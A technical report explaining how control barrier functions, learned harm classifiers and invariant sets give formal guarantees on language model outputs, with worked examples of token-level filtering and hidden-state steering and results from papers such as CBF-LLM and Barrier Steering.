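# Formal safety guarantees for language model outputs using learned harm scores and invariant sets

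## Text generation as a dynamical system, and what an invariance guarantee says

A formal safety guarantee for a language model is a mathematical proof that, under stated conditions, some measurable property of the model's text holds throughout an answer. Researchers who apply control theory to language models usually choose a low harm score as that property. A trained classifier assigns the harm score s to a text or to the model's internal state, with higher scores meaning more toxic or harmful. The designer picks a threshold τ, the highest score that still counts as safe, and adds a component that alters the model's next step when that step would bring the score too close to τ or past it. The proof shows that if the score starts at or below τ, it stays there throughout generation.

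Most other safety methods involve training the model on human preferences, wording its instructions carefully, or screening its answers with a second classifier. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, describe the assurance from such methods as mainly empirical. Training improves behaviour on average, and a classifier on its own detects violations without preventing them. Prevention requires a rule that excludes unsafe steps before the system takes them. Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems that change over time, has long been used to prove properties of such rules. Its theorems apply to anything with a state, a law by which the state changes, and an input that influences the change. Applying them to a language model therefore starts with describing text generation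 in those terms.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The sentence "It is a nice day." has six, counting the full stop. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw number for every token in the vocabulary. The system divides these numbers by a setting called the temperature. A function called softmax then turns the results into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. A lower temperature concentrates more of the probability on the most likely tokens.

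A selector then picks the next token. Greedy search takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The system appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text.

In each of these runs, or passes, the model first replaces every token with an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that stands for it. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, each layer has an attention part, which updates each token's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors of other tokens, and a feedforward part, which transforms each vector by itself. The hidden state z is the vector that represents the text so far at a given layer. It is usually the last token's vector, because the model computes the next-token probabilities from that vector after the final layer.

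### Two clocks

Text generation can be modeled as a dynamical system with either of two time steps. In the first, each step adds one token. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) use this time step in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*. Their state is the entire text x, because the probabilities for the next token depend on everything before it. The state changes through a loop of predicting those probabilities, selecting a token and appending it. They compare the model to a vehicle, the growing text to its path and undesirable text to obstacles. Greedy search makes the path deterministic, while sampling makes it random. An intervention at this time step can change the probabilities just before a token is selected.

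When time is counted in layers, each step is one layer and the trajectory lasts a single forward pass. The state is the collection of token vectors, which starts as embeddings and ends as the final hidden states. The model then predicts a token, which is added to the text, and the layer count restarts for the next pass. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) treats depth as continuous time and models the stack of layers as a differential equation. Its method steers the first token's vector during the pass.

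A guarantee on one clock does not carry over to the other. Suppose a proof keeps the score low throughout the layers of one pass. That covers the prediction of one token. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes, and each pass needs a safe start of its own. A proof on the token clock covers the growing text and places no condition on the hidden states inside any pass. (Coarser steps are possible as well. Ramnauth and colleagues allow a step to be a whole reply or a call to an outside tool, and their law of change then has to include the unpredictable behaviour of the user.)

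### Forward invariance

The barrier function is b = τ − s, where s is the harm score and τ is the threshold. It is zero or positive when the score is at or below the threshold and negative when the score is above it. With a threshold of 0.9, a text that scores 0.1 has b = 0.8. The safe set contains all texts, or all states, at which b ≥ 0. For the mathematics, s is a given function, regardless of how a classifier learns it.

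A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from control invariance, which means that from each point in the set, some sequence of inputs would keep the system inside. Forward invariance depends on the particular controller, which must choose inputs that keep the system in the set.

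Some sensible-looking sets have neither property. Wang and colleagues use the example of a small car on a race track, with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second and maximum braking of 1 metre per second squared. At top speed, the car needs about 1.1 metres to stop. If it is heading straight for the barrier at that speed from ten centimetres away, it is still on the track, but neither braking nor steering can prevent a crash. The set of all states in which the car is on the track is therefore not invariant. The maximal safe set, which contains every state from which the car can stay on the track, includes fewer positions near the edges at higher speeds.

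An action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the basic difficulty of safety-critical control and extends it to conversations between people and AI systems. For example, a half-finished sentence may have an acceptable score even though every available ending would push the score over the threshold. The set b ≥ 0 then contains a state from which leaving the set is unavoidable, so no controller can make the set forward invariant.

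### The barrier conditions

Checking invariance directly would mean examining every possible future from every starting point. Barrier functions replace this with a test at each state. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s. Nagumo's theorem applies to a smooth system without inputs and a smooth barrier function b whose gradient does not vanish where b = 0. Under these conditions, the set b ≥ 0 is invariant if and only if the rate of change of b is zero or positive everywhere on the boundary.

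A criterion that applies only at the boundary is awkward for a controller, which needs to know what to do on the way there. One early remedy was to require that b never decrease anywhere in the set. Ames and colleagues regard this as stronger than necessary, since it forbids the system to move towards the boundary even from far inside. The modern definition is more permissive. A function b is a control barrier function if at every state in the safe set some permitted input u achieves

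db/dt ≥ −α(b),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary b is large, so it may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at b = 0 it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's criterion again. If α(b) = a·b for some positive constant a, the inequality integrates to b(t) ≥ b(0)·e^(−at). The bound decays towards zero and never reaches it. Ames and colleagues also state a converse: for a closed and bounded safe set with the same gradient property, if any controller at all keeps the system inside, then b satisfies this condition on the set. Little is lost by working with it.

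Text arrives in separate steps, so the token clock needs a discrete version:

b(next) ≥ λ·b(now), with λ between 0 and 1.

The retention factor λ is the share of the current barrier value that the next step must preserve. At λ = 1 the barrier value may never fall, while at λ = 0 the next state only has to be safe. Wang and colleagues relate the continuous and discrete conditions by showing that sampling the continuous bound at intervals of Δt yields a discrete bound, with λ = e^(−aΔt) when α(b) = a·b. Robotics papers often write 1 − γ instead of λ. In that notation, *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that a smaller γ keeps the system further from the boundary.

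We can prove by induction that the discrete condition makes the safe set forward invariant. Let b₀ be the barrier value at the start and bₖ its value after k steps. We show that bₖ ≥ λᵏ·b₀ for every k. At k = 0 the two sides are equal. Suppose the inequality holds after k steps. Because λ is not negative, multiplying both sides by λ gives λ·bₖ ≥ λᵏ⁺¹·b₀. The condition gives bₖ₊₁ ≥ λ·bₖ, so bₖ₊₁ ≥ λᵏ⁺¹·b₀, which completes the induction. If b₀ ≥ 0, then λᵏ·b₀ ≥ 0, and so bₖ ≥ 0 for every k. Yin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral*, give essentially this argument for a controller that drives an autonomous racing car.

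If b₀ = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, the barrier value must be at least 0.4 after one step, 0.2 after two and 0.1 after three. With a threshold of 0.9, this means the score can rise from 0.1 to at most 0.5, then 0.7, then 0.8, and it never passes 0.9 however long the text runs. These floors assume the worst case at each step. If the barrier value after the first step is 0.7, the floor for the second step is 0.35 instead of 0.2. The condition also rules out some safe moves. For example, a drop in the barrier value from 0.8 to 0.3 in one step violates it, even though 0.3 is well inside the safe set.

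If generation starts outside the safe set, the condition no longer guarantees that later scores stay within the threshold. Suppose the first score is 0.98, so that b₀ = −0.08. The same algebra gives floors of −0.04, −0.02 and −0.01, so the next three scores may be as high as 0.94, 0.92 and 0.91, all above the threshold. Yin and colleagues prove convergence back to the safe set for this case, but only asymptotically, in the limit of infinitely many steps. At λ = 1 convergence is no longer guaranteed, since b may stay at −0.08 forever, while λ = 0 would require a return in a single step. Recovery also depends on suitable inputs existing outside the safe set, which a definition that covers only the set itself, like that of Wang and colleagues, does not guarantee.

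Ames and colleagues count this pull back towards the set as a practical advantage, because noise and modelling errors can push a real machine out of it. The advantage is smaller for text. A robot may leave the set briefly without hitting anything, but someone reading text as it is generated will already have read the harmful words by the time the output returns to the set.

### The safety filter

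In most states, many inputs satisfy the barrier condition, so the system needs a rule for choosing among them. A safety filter keeps the input the system was about to apply if it satisfies the condition, and otherwise changes it as little as possible so that it does.

For a steering input in continuous time, the filter chooses the u at each moment that minimises the squared distance to the original input, subject to db/dt ≥ −α(b). Suppose that db/dt = −0.6 + 0.5·u, that the original input is u = 0, and that α(b) = b. At b = 0.8 the rate must be at least −0.8. It is already −0.6, so the filter leaves the input unchanged. At b = 0.2 the rate must be at least −0.2, so the filter raises u to 0.8, the smallest input that meets the constraint. The correction increases gradually as b approaches the boundary.

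Engineers developed these filters for vehicles and robots, such as cars that stay in their lane and keep their distance from other cars. *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems* (Agrawal and Sreenath, 2017) presents a discrete form for a two-legged robot walking among moving obstacles. In a language model, the filter changes a probability distribution over tokens or a vector inside the network, so changing it "as little as possible" requires a measure of distance suited to that distribution or vector.

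Sometimes no permitted change satisfies the condition. For control systems, Wang and colleagues give the filter a fallback policy, a controller that can keep the system inside a known invariant set. If the system starts in that set and the filter uses the fallback whenever a step fails its test, the system stays safe indefinitely. For a language model, Ramnauth and colleagues describe the corresponding failure as an empty set of admissible actions, in which case the system must try again, defer its answer or give a prepared response. The barrier inequality does not supply such a response, so someone must show separately that one exists and is safe.

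### The general form of the guarantee

The filter also needs a prediction of how each candidate step would change b. On the token clock this is easy, because the classifier can score the text with the candidate token appended. On the layer clock the filter relies on equations that approximate the network. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) contains a theorem on the effect of model error. In the notation used above, suppose that this error can lower the next barrier value by up to δ, so that the filter guarantees only b(next) ≥ λ·b(now) − δ. The set b ≥ 0 may then no longer be invariant, but the larger set b ≥ −δ/(1 − λ) is. An error of 0.05 with λ = 0.5 lets the score exceed the threshold by up to 0.1. With λ = 0.9 the bound loosens to 0.5, although 0.9 is the stricter setting when the model is exact. This is because a high retention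 factor forces only a slow return to b ≥ 0 from outside it, so errors can accumulate.

The barrier guarantees for language models differ considerably in detail but share a form. If generation starts inside the safe set, every state it reaches has a permitted intervention that satisfies the barrier condition, and the model of the dynamics is right, then a filter that enforces the condition keeps the harm score at or below the threshold. This guarantee applies only to s, the number the classifier produces. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems of this kind on the layer clock, using equations that leave out separate layers, finite numerical precision and the random sampling of tokens. The paper presents the theorems as results about those equations and that score, and makes no claim about how a deployed language model behaves.

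## How a harm score defines a safe set

A barrier guarantee concerns the set where b ≥ 0, so its practical value depends on which texts or states are in that set. The designer determines this by choosing a classifier, its input, its training labels and a threshold.

### The threshold

For a fixed classifier, the boundary of the safe set is the level set of s where inputs score exactly τ. Raising τ by 0.1 adds 0.1 to b = τ − s everywhere, so the safe set can gain members but cannot lose any. A higher threshold may therefore let in more harmful text, while a lower one may block more harmless text.

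As an invented example, suppose a classifier scores 1,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful and 900 harmless:

| Threshold τ | Harmful texts accepted | Harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 3 |

At τ = 0.3 the filter blocks 95 harmful texts and 120 harmless ones. Most of the blocked texts are harmless because harmless texts are much more common. Some errors remain at any threshold. If one harmful text scores 0.2 and one harmless text scores 0.8, any threshold low enough to block the harmful text also blocks the harmless one, so separating them requires a better classifier.

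Researchers often set the threshold at 0.5. MIT's *Training LLMs to self-detoxify their language* (2025) describes an evaluation in which Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater, scored texts from 0 to 1 and anything above 0.5 counted as toxic. If a score is a calibrated probability of harm, 0.5 is the point at which harm is as likely as not. That threshold suits a designer who considers allowing a harmful text and blocking a harmless one equally bad, which they rarely are when the text may contain, say, instructions for making a weapon.

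Two scores can define the same safe set but give different barrier functions, so a retention factor means little without the scale of the score. For example, a probability of harm s with threshold τ = 0.9 defines the same safe set as its log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), with threshold 2.20. If one token raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.72, b falls from 0.40 to 0.18 on the probability scale, which preserves 45% of its value and violates the barrier condition for λ = 0.5. On the log-odds scale, b falls from 2.20 to 1.25, which preserves 57% and satisfies the condition.

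### What the classifier receives

Some classifiers take a finished answer as input. The safe set then contains only complete answers, which works for evaluation, but a filter can't use it to judge an answer that is still being generated.

A filter that acts at every token has to score unfinished text. Self-disciplined autoregressive sampling, the method MIT describes, narrows the vocabulary to roughly ten plausible candidates for, say, the twelfth token. It then scores the first eleven tokens together with each candidate, using a linear classifier on the language model's own embeddings. A positive score means the text is nontoxic, so the classifier's output already works as a barrier function with its boundary at zero. But the classifier is trained on prompts with completed responses and human ratings of their toxicity. The method assumes that a boundary learned from whole responses also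 classifies fragments correctly, even though fragments are often more ambiguous than finished sentences.

On the layer clock, Singh and colleagues score only the last token's vector, so their safe set does not restrict the vectors of the other tokens. Their proofs also need a score with continuous second derivatives. Many classifiers have kinks, and some are available only as a service that returns a number. In these cases, the filter must use a smooth substitute. If the substitute is never more than η away from the real score, and the filter keeps the substitute at least ε below the threshold τ, with ε larger than η, then the real score stays at or below τ − ε + η. With τ = 0.9, ε = 0.08 and η = 0.05, that is 0.87. The bound η has to hold for every possible vector, which a small error on a test sample does not establish.

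Other methods score the hidden state z at one or more layers. This takes little extra compute, because the language model already computes z and no second language model has to read the text. The safe set is then a region in the space of hidden states, which has 1,536 dimensions for Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, and 4,096 for Llama 2 7B. A vector in this region need not correspond to any text, but the classifier still assigns it a score. This matters when a filter changes a hidden state to one the model would not have produced.

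### Half-spaces, polytopes and curved regions

A linear probe is the simplest classifier for hidden states: it takes a weighted sum of the coordinates. Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, train one probe for each layer on 30,000 online comments that people had labelled toxic or nontoxic. The probe has two outputs, and softmax turns them into a probability of toxicity. If w is the difference between the weights for "nontoxic" and those for "toxic", this probability equals 1/(1 + exp(−(−w·z))), or more simply 1/(1 + exp(w·z)). Requiring it to be at most p gives

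w·z ≥ ln(1/p − 1).

The states that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, the part of the space on one side of a plane. The right-hand side is 2.20 at p = 0.1, 0 at p = 0.5 and −2.20 at p = 0.9. Changing the threshold moves the plane without tilting it, by a distance equal to the change in the right-hand side divided by the length of w.

The probe reduces thousands of coordinates to the single number w·z and discards all other differences between states. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes a plane can separate toxic from nontoxic states at each layer. No single plane can separate harmful states from harmless ones if the harmful states lie on opposite sides of them.

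Several planes can enclose a polytope, the set of points that satisfy several linear inequalities at once. Each inequality contributes a flat face, or facet. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) borrows this shape from the theory of sequential decisions under constraints. In that theory, one can use examples of safe behaviour to build a cautious, flat-faced estimate of the set of safe policies. That result concerns features averaged over everything a policy does, whereas the learned polytope tests one hidden state at a time. The theory makes flat faces a reasonable guess for language models, but it does not prove that the safe region has them.

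Their polytope is also defined on features computed from the hidden states. A layer called the concept encoder maps each state to 16,384 features and sets negative values to zero, and the linear inequalities apply to these features. In the space of hidden states, the boundary of the safe region is still made of flat pieces, but the region can have dents or split into separate parts. For example, suppose a one-dimensional state z has the features max(0, z) and max(0, −z), and their sum must be at least 1. This is a single linear inequality in the features, but it accepts all z that are at least 1 or at most −1 and excludes the values in between.

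Some facets came to correspond to particular kinds of harm, although training used only the labels safe and unsafe. When Chen and colleagues masked words in sentences about child abuse, one facet responded mainly to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying. Many other facets were rarely active. Classification accuracy across 14 categories of harm rose with the number of facets up to about 30 and then levelled off.

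A neural network with several layers can draw a curved boundary. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses networks that reduce a hidden state in five steps to a single number, which serves directly as b. (In terms of a score and a threshold, s = −b and τ = 0.) The networks use only smooth functions, so b has a gradient everywhere and a filter can compute the direction in which b rises. By default there are four such barriers, with about as many parameters in total as the polytope model. The extra flexibility seems to matter, since replacing the networks with linear probes raised the share of harmful answers from 0.86% to 2.89% in a test that combined 14 barriers.

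### Training a barrier

When a safe set requires b₁ ≥ 0, b₂ ≥ 0 and so on, a safe state has to pass every test, while failing one is enough to exclude an unsafe state. Tran and colleagues build this asymmetry into the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Each safe state z adds

Σₖ max(0, −bₖ(z)),

which is zero only if no barrier is negative. Each unsafe state adds

max(0, minₖ bₖ(z) + m),

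which is zero only if the lowest barrier value is −m or less, where m is a positive training margin. A weight on the second term sets how heavily missed harm counts relative to wrongly excluded safe states.

With two barriers and m = 0.1, a safe state with values 0.3 and −0.2 adds 0.2 to the loss because it fails the second test. An unsafe state with values 0.4 and −0.05 adds 0.05 because it is outside the safe set by less than the full margin. With values 0.4 and −0.3 it would add nothing, even if the first barrier still accepted it. Each barrier can therefore specialise in some kinds of harm. The polytope's training follows the same logic, with an extra rule that distributes the unsafe examples among the facets so that one facet does not end up excluding them all.

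The neural version applies a margin only to unsafe states. A safe state exactly on the boundary adds nothing to the training loss, so training does not push safe states into the interior, where a filter would have more room to act.

Both terms are also computed on each state separately, without comparing the barrier value at one token with the value at the next. A low loss therefore shows that the network classifies its training states well, but not that any intervention can satisfy the barrier condition. Tran and colleagues assume that one can, by modeling the dynamics so that the filter can move the hidden state in any direction.

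### Where the labels come from

Training requires a label for every hidden state, but people and automatic judges label whole responses. Usually, every token's hidden state gets the label of the whole response. If a 200-token answer opens with a greeting and turns harmful at token 60, the first 59 hidden states are still labeled unsafe.

Tran and colleagues started from 320 harmful behaviours in HarmBench, a benchmark for adversarial testing, and obtained about 2.75 million labelled hidden states for each model. But states from the same response resemble one another, and the harms are only as varied as the 320 behaviours. Fewer than 4% of the states from Llama 2 7B were unsafe, compared with 54% of those from Ministral 8B, so the boundary for Llama is based on far fewer unsafe examples.

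The justification for inheritance is that a hidden state summarises the prompt and everything written so far. After a request for bomb-making instructions, the state behind the word "Sure" differs from the state behind the same word after a request for a cake recipe, and it may well contain signs of what is coming. An early label is therefore best read as a forecast. Suppose 100 responses pass through nearly the same early state and 30 of them turn out harmful. The training data then contain 30 unsafe labels and 70 safe ones for that state, and the learned barrier reflects how often the model goes on to produce a harmful response without intervention.

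Chen and colleagues also use inherited labels for their HarmBench experiments, and they similarly interpret a label as indicating whether the expected future cost stays within a budget. Cheng and colleagues train their probes only on the hidden state at the last token of each comment, so the training data includes no hidden states from the middle of a text, even though the probes are applied to every partial text during generation.

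### Merging several barriers

With several barriers, the exact test for the safe set is whether the smallest bₖ is at least zero. The minimum is awkward for a filter that relies on gradients, because it has a kink wherever two barriers tie for lowest. Tran and colleagues replace it with the log-sum-exp formula, a smooth approximation:

B = −(1/κ) ln Σₖ exp(−κ bₖ),

where κ is a positive number that sets how closely B follows the minimum.

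With κ = 10 and barrier values of 0.5 and 0.2, the two exponentials are 0.0067 and 0.1353. Their sum is 0.1420, its logarithm is about −1.95, and B is about 0.195, just below the true minimum of 0.2. The lower barrier largely determines B and receives about 95% of the weight in its gradient, so a correction based on B would mostly raise that barrier.

If both values are 0.05, each exponential is 0.607, their sum is 1.213, and B is about −0.019. The state therefore fails the merged test even though it passes both individual tests.

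B never exceeds the smallest bₖ, because the sum is never smaller than its largest term. B ≥ 0 therefore implies that every separate test is passed. The sum is also at most K times its largest term, where K is the number of barriers, so B lies at most (ln K)/κ below the minimum. This gap is 0.069 for two barriers and κ = 10, and 0.014 for four barriers and κ = 100, the default in the HarmBench experiments.

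The gap can be large when κ is small. In their experiment with 14 barriers, one for each category of harm, Tran and colleagues set κ to 0.01, which allows a gap of up to 264. A state can then have B ≥ 0 only if at least one of its 14 barriers reaches 264. If the networks' outputs are all lower than that, the merged safe set is empty, and B can only determine the direction and size of a correction. It did this well, with 0.86% of answers harmful at κ = 0.01 compared with 7.59% at κ = 50, probably because a small κ spreads the correction over all 14 categories. In the HarmBench setting, however, lowering κ from 100 to 1 reduced Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 71% to 44%.

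The published algorithm checks the separate barriers first and intervenes only when one of them is negative. It would not intervene on the state with two values of 0.05, even though that state lies outside the merged set. In the paper's main text, the trigger is instead a violation of the merged condition. The difference matters because the paper's theorem is about the merged set.

### Harmless, accepted and still avoidable

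Three sets are easy to confuse: the texts that are actually harmless, the texts or states that the score classifies as safe, and the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which some sequence of interventions can still avoid harm.

A text can score as safe and still be harmful. A calm, polite answer with working instructions for a poison may get a low score from a classifier trained on insults. Tran and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with scoring hidden states. The state at layer 20 may look safe while the later layers and token selection still produce harmful text.

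The opposite error is blocking harmless text, which can happen to a history essay that quotes a slur in order to explain it. Chen and colleagues measured a severe case when they used their polytope as a hard filter, which replaced the next token with "Sorry" whenever the model's state fell outside the polytope. Ministral's accuracy on MMLU dropped from 63.4% to 28.5%, although exam questions are generally harmless. The same rule lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points each for Llama 2 and Qwen2.

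Whether a text belongs to the maximal safe set depends on the permitted interventions as well as on the text. Suppose an answer so far reads "You are a complete and utter", and the filter can choose only among the model's ten most likely next tokens, all of them insults. The filter cannot avoid an insult, so the text is outside the maximal safe set, however low its harm score. If the filter could choose from the whole vocabulary, it could continue with "delight", and the same text would be in the set.

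A score can also reject a state from which harm is easy to avoid. Right after an adversarial prompt, the model has not started its answer and could still refuse. But if most of the training responses to such prompts were harmful, the classifier will have learned from the inherited labels to give the first hidden states a high score. The score forecasts what the model usually does from a state, but the state belongs to the maximal safe set if any available intervention could keep the model from causing harm.

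## Guarantees over tokens: filtering the next-token distribution

A filter can enforce the barrier condition at each step of generation by testing every possible next token and ruling out those that fail. Miyaoka and Inoue built such a filter in *CBF-LLM* (2024), and their 2025 paper adds an optimality proof, a version that looks several tokens ahead, and more experiments. The filter sits between the language model and the selector. It needs only the next-token probabilities and a classifier that can score text, not the model's weights or hidden states, so a developer can add it to an existing model or switch it off without retraining.

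### The rule for each token

Let x be the text so far and x + t the same text with token t appended. The filter computes b(x + t) for each candidate token t and sets the token's probability to zero if b(x + t) is less than λ·b(x). It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and the selector draws a token as usual.

Suppose that b(x) = 0.40 and λ = 0.5, so that the next barrier value must be at least 0.20, and that the model has four candidate tokens:

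| Token | Probability | b(x + t) | Passes? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | no | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | yes | 0.67 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.22 | yes | 0.33 |
| D | 0.05 | −0.20 | no | 0 |

Token A is the likeliest of the four, and the text would still be in the safe set after it, since 0.10 is positive. The filter blocks it because it would reduce the barrier value by three quarters in a single step. Miyaoka and Inoue intend this, because they want to exclude both tokens that make the text undesirable at once and tokens that only steer it in that direction.

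At λ = 0 the filter blocks only D, and the other three get probabilities of about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. The rule is then a plain blocklist, which removes a token only if the text would leave the safe set. At λ = 1 the next barrier value must be at least 0.40. None of the four tokens reaches that, so generation cannot continue. (In the 2025 paper, Miyaoka and Inoue at one point call λ = 1 equivalent to the blocklist, but by their own formula the blocklist is λ = 0.)

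B is twice as likely as C both before and after filtering. *アドオン型の LLMアライメント* (宮岡 and 井上, 2025), a Japanese-language paper by the same two researchers, contrasts this with alignment by training. Several training methods aim for a distribution that multiplies the original probability of an answer by exp(r/β), where r is a reward for that answer and β is a positive constant. This factor also changes the ratios between acceptable answers, and it is never exactly zero, so it cannot remove a forbidden answer the way a filter that multiplies by 0 or 1 can. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about fine-tuning in general, which can make a forbidden text very unlikely but cannot remove it.

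### The smallest change at each step

Miyaoka and Inoue measure how much the filter changes the probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution Q from the original distribution P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σₜ Q(t) ln(Q(t)/P(t)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm. Among all distributions that give failing tokens zero probability, the one obtained by removing those tokens from P and renormalising provably has the smallest KL divergence from P.

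They prove this with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for minimising a quantity under constraints, but there is a shorter way. Let A be the set of passing tokens, P(A) their total original probability, and Q* the renormalised distribution, so that Q*(t) = P(t)/P(A) for every passing token. Substituting P(t) = P(A)·Q*(t) into the definition gives, for any Q that uses only passing tokens,

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q*) − ln P(A).

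The last term is the same for every such Q. The first term on the right is zero if Q = Q* and positive otherwise, so Q* is the minimiser, and the minimum is −ln P(A).

In the example, the passing tokens have a total probability of 0.45, so the filtered distribution has a KL divergence from the original of −ln 0.45, or about 0.80 nats. Giving B and C equal probabilities would raise the divergence to 0.86 nats, and always choosing B would raise it to 1.20. The blocklist's divergence is only 0.05 nats, because it removes 5% of the probability.

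Even the smallest possible change to the distribution can be large. If the passing tokens have a combined probability of one in a thousand, that change is 6.9 nats, and the selector has to pick a token that the model would almost never have produced.

The theorem also covers only one token at a time, and making the smallest change at each token need not make the smallest change to the distribution over whole texts. Kim and colleagues show that the closest distribution over whole texts that satisfies the constraint is the original conditioned on it, so permitted texts keep their relative probabilities. Removing tokens at each step generally produces a different distribution.

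*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a token filter reverses the ranking of two permitted outputs. A model recommends products for a shop that sells "soccer gloves" and "used soccer shoes" but no new soccer shoes. The model begins with "soccer" 60% of the time and then continues with "shoes" 90% of the time. Before filtering, "used soccer shoes" has a probability of 0.324 and "soccer gloves" 0.06, so the used shoes are more than five times as likely. The filter allows "soccer" because a permitted product starts with it, then blocks "shoes", which leaves only "gloves". After filtering, the gloves have a probability of 0.60 and the used shoes 0.36.

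Ye and colleagues also prove that this distortion has no upper limit. If the original model puts a share p of its probability on forbidden texts, there are models and sets of permitted texts for which the KL divergence between the ideal distribution and the filtered one is at least a constant times ln(1/(1 − p)), which grows without bound as p approaches 1. They consider a fixed list of permitted texts, but a barrier filter has the same weakness, because a token can pass the filter by a wide margin and still lead to a point where only odd continuations pass.

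### The cost of searching

Llama 3, the open model from Meta that Miyaoka and Inoue use, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. An exact filter would have to run the classifier on all of them at every step. CBF-LLM instead checks tokens from most to least likely and stops once K have passed. In the example with K = 2, the classifier scores A, B and C but not D.

Stopping early preserves the safety argument because every remaining token has passed the test. However, the search also discards acceptable tokens further down the list, which weakens the optimality result. With K = 1, the filter would stop at B and always select it, giving a divergence from the original distribution of 1.20 nats instead of 0.80.

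Each step takes K classifier calls plus one for each rejected token. With K = 30, the value used in the single-token experiments, a 30-token text takes at least 900 calls. When few tokens pass, the search goes far down the list, and the published algorithm has no stopping condition if fewer than K tokens pass in total.

Miyaoka and Inoue suggest adding a separate filter for each new goal, such as a readability filter for children's texts on top of one for positive content. A token then has to pass every filter. In the four-token example, the first filter rejects A and D, so a second filter that rejects B and C would leave no tokens to choose from.

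### Looking several tokens ahead

A filter that tests every token can never produce a sentence whose opening fails the test, even if the whole sentence would pass. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which the filter would probably stop at "clumsy". Their extension tests blocks of H tokens instead. The unfiltered model generates a block y, and the filter keeps it if b(x + y) ≥ λ·b(x). Once K blocks have passed, the filter chooses one at random, weighted by the model's probability for each, and appends it to the text.

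The test applies only at the end of each block, and so does the guarantee. With H = 3, the score may cross the threshold after the first or second token of a block, and an answer that stops there is not covered by the guarantee. The retention factor also applies per block. If b starts at 0.8 and λ = 0.5, the floor after six tokens is 0.2 with blocks of three, compared with 0.0125 when the filter tests every token. The same λ is therefore stricter with blocks than with single tokens over the same length of text.

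The optimality result does not carry over to the look-ahead method, because likely blocks appear more often among the candidates and the weighting then favours them again. If two passing blocks have original probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, renormalising would make the first twice as likely as the second. With many candidates, the look-ahead method makes it about four times as likely.

If a block is as long as the whole answer and K = 1, the method becomes rejection sampling. The model writes a complete answer, and if the answer fails, the system discards it and tries again. Kim and colleagues show that this procedure produces exactly the closest distribution over whole texts. Its drawback is the waiting time, which averages ten attempts when one answer in ten passes.

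### Experiments on positive sentiment

The CBF-LLM experiments aimed to keep text positive in tone, and none of them tested harm. The classifier was a version of RoBERTa, a smaller language model, trained to rate text as negative, neutral or positive. The barrier function b was the positive score minus the larger of the other two, so a text rated 0.5 positive, 0.3 neutral and 0.2 negative has b = 0.2. In this report's notation, s is the larger of the negative and neutral scores minus the positive score, and τ = 0. The resulting safe set excludes dry statements of fact and may include dangerous instructions written in a cheerful tone.

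The language model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. In the 2024 experiment it continued a single opening, "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but", 100 times with each filter, for up to 30 tokens. The blocklist rejected an average of 210 candidate tokens per text, while the barrier filter rejected 138 at λ = 0.2 and 162 at λ = 0.7. The barrier filter probably rejects fewer tokens, despite being stricter, because the blocklist lets the barrier value get close to zero, where many of the next candidates would push it below zero. Miyaoka and Inoue did observe that the blocklist often chose tokens near that boundary. They concluded that the barrier filter reaches the same goal with fewer interventions.

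The 2025 experiment used 50 openings of five tokens each from posts on Reddit. Miyaoka and Inoue picked posts whose opening scored positive but whose unfiltered continuation did not. GPT-5-mini, a model from OpenAI, rated the results for naturalness and positiveness on a scale from 0 to 10, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Filter | Rejected tokens per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
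|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| λ = 0 (blocklist) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| λ = 0.2 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| λ = 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| λ = 0.6 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| λ = 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| λ = 1 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

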